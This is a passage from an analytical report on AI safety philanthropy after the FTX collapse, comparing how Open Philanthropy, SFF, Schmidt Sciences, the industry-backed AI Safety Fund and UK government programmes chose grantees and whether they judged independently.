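Someone could test the staff's view by checking whether people discovered by regrantors had more trouble finding new money than organisations that every funder knew. If the staff were right, AI safety would have been more exposed than the fund's other causes, since regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants. However, another funder, the LTFF, had already been making small grants to individuals for years.

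The fund had made grants for only eight months, too little time for most organisations to have built their budgets around it. ARC could go back to its earlier donors. An organisation that had depended on one funder for five years would have had staff, leases and computing contracts that it could not keep paying for if the funding ended at a few months' notice. The collapse is therefore better evidence about losing new money than about losing a long-standing supporter, which Open Philanthropy was for many AI safety groups.

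### A study that someone could still run

The Future Fund's website is gone, but archived copies of its grant lists are still available, and Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF publish theirs. A small team could use these lists to track what happened to every AI grantee, instead of only the few that journalists found.

The team would first list the Future Fund's AI grantees and pair each with someone who won a similar grant elsewhere in 2022, matched on grant size, career stage and number of earlier papers. It would then search the other funders' lists through 2023 for the same names, to see who received replacement money. It would use employers' pages and publications to record whether each person was working on AI safety in each half-year from 2021 to 2025. American nonprofits publish tax returns, which would show how much of an organisation's income had come from FTX.

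With these records the team could estimate the gap between the two groups in every half-year separately:

$$Y_{it} = a_i + g_t + \sum_{k} b_k\, D_i\, \mathbf{1}[t = k] + e_{it}$$

*Y* is the outcome for person *i* in half-year *t*. *a* is each person's usual level, *g* is the effect of whatever affected everyone in that half-year, and *e* is what remains unexplained. *D* is one for people who lost FTX money and zero for the others. The bold **1** is one when *t* is the half-year *k* and zero otherwise, so each *b* is the gap between the groups in that half-year, compared with the gap in the last half-year before the collapse.

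If the gaps before the collapse are close to zero, the two groups were on similar paths and the comparison is believable. A gap that opens in 2023 and closes by 2025 would mean that FTX grantees were set back but recovered, while one that stays open would mean that some left for good.

With 76 people in each group and half of the comparison group still in the field, the team could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more, by the formula given earlier for a near-miss study. Evaluations and interpretability would have only a handful of grantees each, so a separate estimate for either would be useless. The lists are also incomplete. By one reader's count, the archived grants total about $133 million, but the fund had awarded $160 million by September. The missing grants may be the latest ones, which were the most likely to be unpaid when FTX failed.

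The fund's private records could support a better study. Parker Whitfill, a reader of the June update, suggested that Beckstead and colleagues use their reviewers' scores to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. The fund gave about 340 of the 1,700 open-call applications a first score of at least six out of ten and funded about 60 of those, leaving about 280 well-rated applicants without a grant. It had also partly randomised which of its outside advisers received a budget and which could only recommend grants. Whitfill pointed out that this would help show what makes a good grantmaker. But the scores cover every cause, and only 15 of the 69 winners worked on AI.

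Open Philanthropy may hold the most useful data. Its applicants had all just lost money from the same source, and it funded some and refused others. Comparing applicants it barely accepted with those it barely refused would show how a replacement grant affected people who had already begun the work. Open Philanthropy would need its reviewers' notes to identify the close decisions, since it did not describe a scoring system for the call. But it knows who applied, and each applicant has now had about four years to stay in AI safety or leave.

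## Did other funders steer independently of Open Philanthropy?

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest AI safety funder left, but researchers could still apply elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept making grants, four AI companies started a fund in late 2023, Schmidt Sciences announced its first AI safety grants in 2025, and governments began making grants too. If these funders formed their own judgments, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy rejected had several more chances, and Open Philanthropy's choices mattered less than one would expect from its budget. Having several funders made little difference to that researcher if the others followed Open Philanthropy's lead or asked the same advisers.

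### A fund backed by AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 25 October 2023 (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). The fund started with more than $10 million from the companies, Jaan Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* does not break this total down by donor. The fund's main aim was to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and better methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

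The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. For the first round, in April 2024, the fund invited specific researchers instead of holding an open competition (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). Early grants paid for two biology benchmarks, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, many with original photographs. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons.

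In late 2024 the fund opened its second round to anyone with a suitable project on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents or synthetic content. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $500,000 or $600,000, depending on the topic. More than 100 teams applied and 11 shared over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research won money to build monitors that detect scheming, FutureHouse to write benchmarks for designing experiments, and Morgan State University to compare people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI. The Forum announced the winners in December 2025, more than ten months after the last deadline.

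This was a small programme. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks alone paid out about two and a half times the fund's initial funding.

### Can companies fairly pay for tests of their own models?

There is a good case for making AI companies pay for safety tests, since they profit from the models. Pooling the money also means a researcher who embarrasses one company does not depend on that company alone for funding. The four companies said the fund was part of keeping the promise they made at the White House in 2023 to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems.

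The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity described the fund as independent of its donors and promised that criticising them would not disqualify a proposal. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, plan for outside scientists to check their findings, and justify any limit on public access to the results.

These rules offer some protection to critics who apply, but they have less effect on which questions get funded. The fund pays only for research on models already deployed, so its grants cannot support the pre-release testing for which METR and Apollo are known. Many of its topics concern what criminals or terrorists might do with a model. Companies need tests for such misuse for their own safety policies, so the fund may partly be paying for work they would otherwise have had to do themselves. Judging by the titles of the 11 projects, it has not funded anyone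 to check whether companies keep their promises.

The launch plan also gave experts from AI companies a formal role, on an advisory committee with independent experts and experienced grantmakers. Meridian, an outside administrator, separated the committee's industry members from the money until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund. A notice on the AI Safety Fund website presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may help researchers find out what companies need, but the takeover removed the safeguard of an outside administrator.

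Funders may also influence the release of results. The Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio also funded a study of whether AI helps novices carry out a laboratory procedure. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to decide whether and when to publish the findings. That is reasonable for research that could help someone make a weapon, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether findings are withheld out of caution or to avoid bad news.

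There is no sign that a company blocked a proposal or a result. The best place to look would be the rejected applications, which would show whether studies likely to embarrass the donors were turned down more often than others of similar quality.

### Schmidt Sciences

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024. In February 2025, it announced its first AI safety round, which gave 27 projects an average of about $370,000 each (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The programme funded work on methods for testing and evaluating language models. Recipients included Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board. The Center for AI Safety offered computing, and OpenAI offered access to its models.

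The project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* show that much of the round was about measurement. Two of the 27 projects, for example, study contamination, which is when a model does well on a test because it saw the questions in training. One of them is also the only project with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title.

In March 2025 Schmidt Sciences opened a second call for proposals, on models that use extra computing power to reason before they answer. Applicants could request up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months, and the call led to at least 20 projects. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) attributes the choice of subject to the recent success of such models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The call therefore looks like a response to AI progress rather than to another funder.

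Schmidt Sciences offered larger grants in 2026, with up to $1 million in one tier and $1–5 million or more in another, and said it was most interested in the larger projects. It wanted evaluations that predict how a model will behave in real use and still work after developers train models to pass them. It also ran a joint call on the safety of interacting AI agents, with grants of up to $1 million (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*).

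Schmidt Sciences keeps more control after making an award than a funder that commits several years of general support. It funds large projects one year at a time and renews them if they are progressing towards the goals in the proposal, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies can take part but cannot lead a project.

### How SFF divides Jaan Tallinn's money

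SFF asks a changing group of outsiders, called recommenders, to evaluate applications for Tallinn. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. Suppose that a recommender gives the first dollar to group A 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $1 million, and the first dollar to group B 6 points, falling to zero at $600,000. With $800,000 to spend, the best split is $600,000 for A and $200,000 for B, because another dollar would then be worth 4 points to either. (The numbers are invented.)

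Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each. The average of all the recommenders also counts as an extra, simulated recommender. Software combines all the curves, the recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can then make final adjustments.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the results for 12 recommenders, six on a main track and three each on "freedom" and "fairness" tracks. Together they recommended $34.3 million, well above the expected $10–20 million. They disagreed sharply. The freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The main track recommended $46,000, even though two of the main track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. All of SecureBio's $754,000 came from the main track.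 A committee that had to reach a consensus would probably have given both organizations less.

This process makes SFF more likely than most funders to back unusual work. Five groups known for evaluations or interpretability (METR, Palisade Research, FAR.AI, SecureBio and Timaeus) received a combined $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total. The largest recommendations went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts, and the AI Policy Institute. SFF's list would have looked very different if it had copied Open Philanthropy's enthusiasm for benchmarks.

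Three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) served again in 2025. Tallinn's published priorities guide the recommenders, but according to Granted AI's copy of the fund's website, they can and sometimes do choose projects outside those priorities.

In 2025, SFF also began to tie some of its money to other donors' decisions. About $9.7 million, or 28% of the total, was in matching pledges, which a group could collect only by raising money elsewhere. METR's $548,000 included $428,000 on these terms. SFF wanted to attract more donors and make groups less dependent on any one of them. But a large outside donor could also unlock Tallinn's money by giving its own, so the two payments would not reflect independent judgments about the group.

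### Government grants

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025. More than 800 teams applied and 60 won grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total at £27 million (about $36 million), less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025 alone. Not all of the money is public. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian governments.

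The programme reached people whom earlier funders had mostly missed, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. But it also paid for work by Surya Ganguli, whom Open Philanthropy had funded for interpretability in 2022, and by LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Bengio and Kolter sit on the programme's advisory board, and Schmidt Sciences had already funded both. The board guides overall strategy, while expert reviewers and a separate panel assess proposals, so Bengio's seat doesn't mean he approved LawZero's grant.

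A smaller UK AISI programme made 20 initial awards of £200,000 each, according to Granted AI's *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*. It covered subjects such as misinformation and protecting critical infrastructure, which are mostly outside evaluations and interpretability. In the United States, Open Philanthropy helped fund the National Science Foundation's AI safety grants. Government grants added money and applicants, but philanthropists and companies often helped fund them.

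### The same names on different lists

Several groups and professors received money from more than one of the main funders. A dash means that no grant is known.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy | SFF | Schmidt Sciences | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2025 and earlier | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Apollo Research | 2023, 2024 | 2023 | – | 2025 |
| METR | Through ARC, 2022 | 2023, 2025 | Yes, date unclear | – |
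| FutureHouse | 2024 | – | – | 2025 |
| Arvind Narayanan | 2024 | – | 2025 | – |
| Karthik Narasimhan | 2024 | – | 2025 | – |
| Graham Neubig | 2024 | – | 2025 | – |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | 2022, 2024 | – | 2025 | – |
| Huan Sun | 2025 | – | 2025 | – |

Of the 11 recipients traced to Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, four later won Schmidt funding and a fifth, FutureHouse, won a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The newer funders also overlapped with each other. Schmidt Sciences chose Daniel Kang and Bo Li at the University of Illinois (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*), and the AI Safety Fund paid for tests of hacking by AI agents at the same university.

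This much overlap could easily arise without any copying. If two funders choose *a* and *b* recipients independently from the same pool of *N* equally attractive groups, they will on average have

$$\text{shared recipients} = \frac{a \times b}{N}$$

Open Philanthropy's call has 11 known recipients, and Granted AI lists 25 teams in Schmidt's first round. If both funders had picked at random from 200 groups, they would have shared one or two on average. They shared four, which is the average for random picks from about 69 groups. Plausibly, only about 70 groups were strong candidates for a grant to test language models in 2024, so the overlap alone can't show whether one funder influenced the other.

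### Agreement or imitation?

If funders chose independently, they would often pick the strongest groups but differ about the rest, and each would make some of its choices before the others did. If they imitated Open Philanthropy, its grantees would win further grants more often than equally good researchers it had narrowly rejected, and new funders would start funding subjects soon after it did.

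Open Philanthropy usually made its grants before Schmidt Sciences or the AI Safety Fund did, but this does not show that they imitated it. It had been making grants for years before either existed, so it would have come first even if neither had looked at its list. Huan Sun's funding is evidence against imitation, since Schmidt Sciences chose her team months before she won her grants from Open Philanthropy. METR's may be too, since SFF and Schmidt Sciences have supported it directly and Open Philanthropy is not known to have done so.

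Other funders' choice of subjects gives little evidence that they imitated Open Philanthropy. The AI companies announced a fund for evaluations in October 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy published its call for agent benchmarks. Both announcements followed the release of GPT-4 and a year of political interest in testing. Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy both asked for evaluations with "construct validity", but the term is standard in psychology, and anyone thinking carefully about bad benchmarks might have borrowed it.

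The evidence that funders shared information is better. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board has included a senior program officer from Open Philanthropy, a member of OpenAI's technical staff and the manager of another AI safety fund, according to Granted AI's copy of the programme's page. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, and Open Philanthropy made a similar request in one of its application forms. Schmidt Sciences holds an annual meeting where its researchers can meet other funders. After its 2025 round, SFF published a list of further groups it thought other donors should support (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025)).

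Advice of this kind can save a new funder from expensive mistakes, and an Open Philanthropy officer may have suggested names that Schmidt Sciences would have found anyway. But the officer may also have passed on Open Philanthropy's blind spots. Both funders could then turn down a researcher because one officer thought the researcher's approach unpromising.

One funder can also affect another without any contact. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund both consider an applicant's track record, and a grant from Open Philanthropy helps a professor build one. In the Dutch study of early-career grants, winning one grant made it easier to win the next. If the same is true in AI safety, Open Philanthropy's early choices influenced which researchers looked fundable to other funders.

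### FAR.AI's five funders

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters behind the nonprofit's funding commitments for 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

The five funders overlap. Tallinn provides SFF's money, and both he and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found CSET in 2019. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, holds a fellowship from another Schmidt programme (*Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*). Most of this money therefore probably came originally from three wealthy donors or couples and a few AI companies.

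The five also gave very different amounts. SFF recommended $919,000, including a $719,000 matching pledge, and the AI Safety Fund's open calls allowed at most $600,000, so together they could have supplied only about 5% of the $30 million. Schmidt's safety grants that year were also mostly small, so Coefficient Giving probably supplied most of the money. Losing Coefficient Giving would leave FAR.AI much less secure than a list of five funders suggests.

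Even five equal donors would not amount to five separate opinions if they relied on the same information. When the errors in *n* judgments have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If five funders' decisions have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent decisions. FAR.AI may well deserve its support, but having five funders is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

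On the whole, the evidence suggests that funders made similar choices more because they drew on the same candidates and advisers than because they copied Open Philanthropy. SFF chose most independently. Schmidt Sciences had its own money and subjects, but one of its advisers was an Open Philanthropy officer. Schmidt's review records could show how much this mattered, because they would show whether reviewers knew which applicants Open Philanthropy already supported and whether those applicants scored higher than others with similar proposals.

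These alternatives also came late and did little for interpretability. Neither the AI Safety Fund nor Schmidt's safety programme made a grant before 2024. In 2022, interpretability researchers outside companies who failed to win Open Philanthropy's support could apply to SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund (which got much of its money from Open Philanthropy) or, for a few months, FTX.
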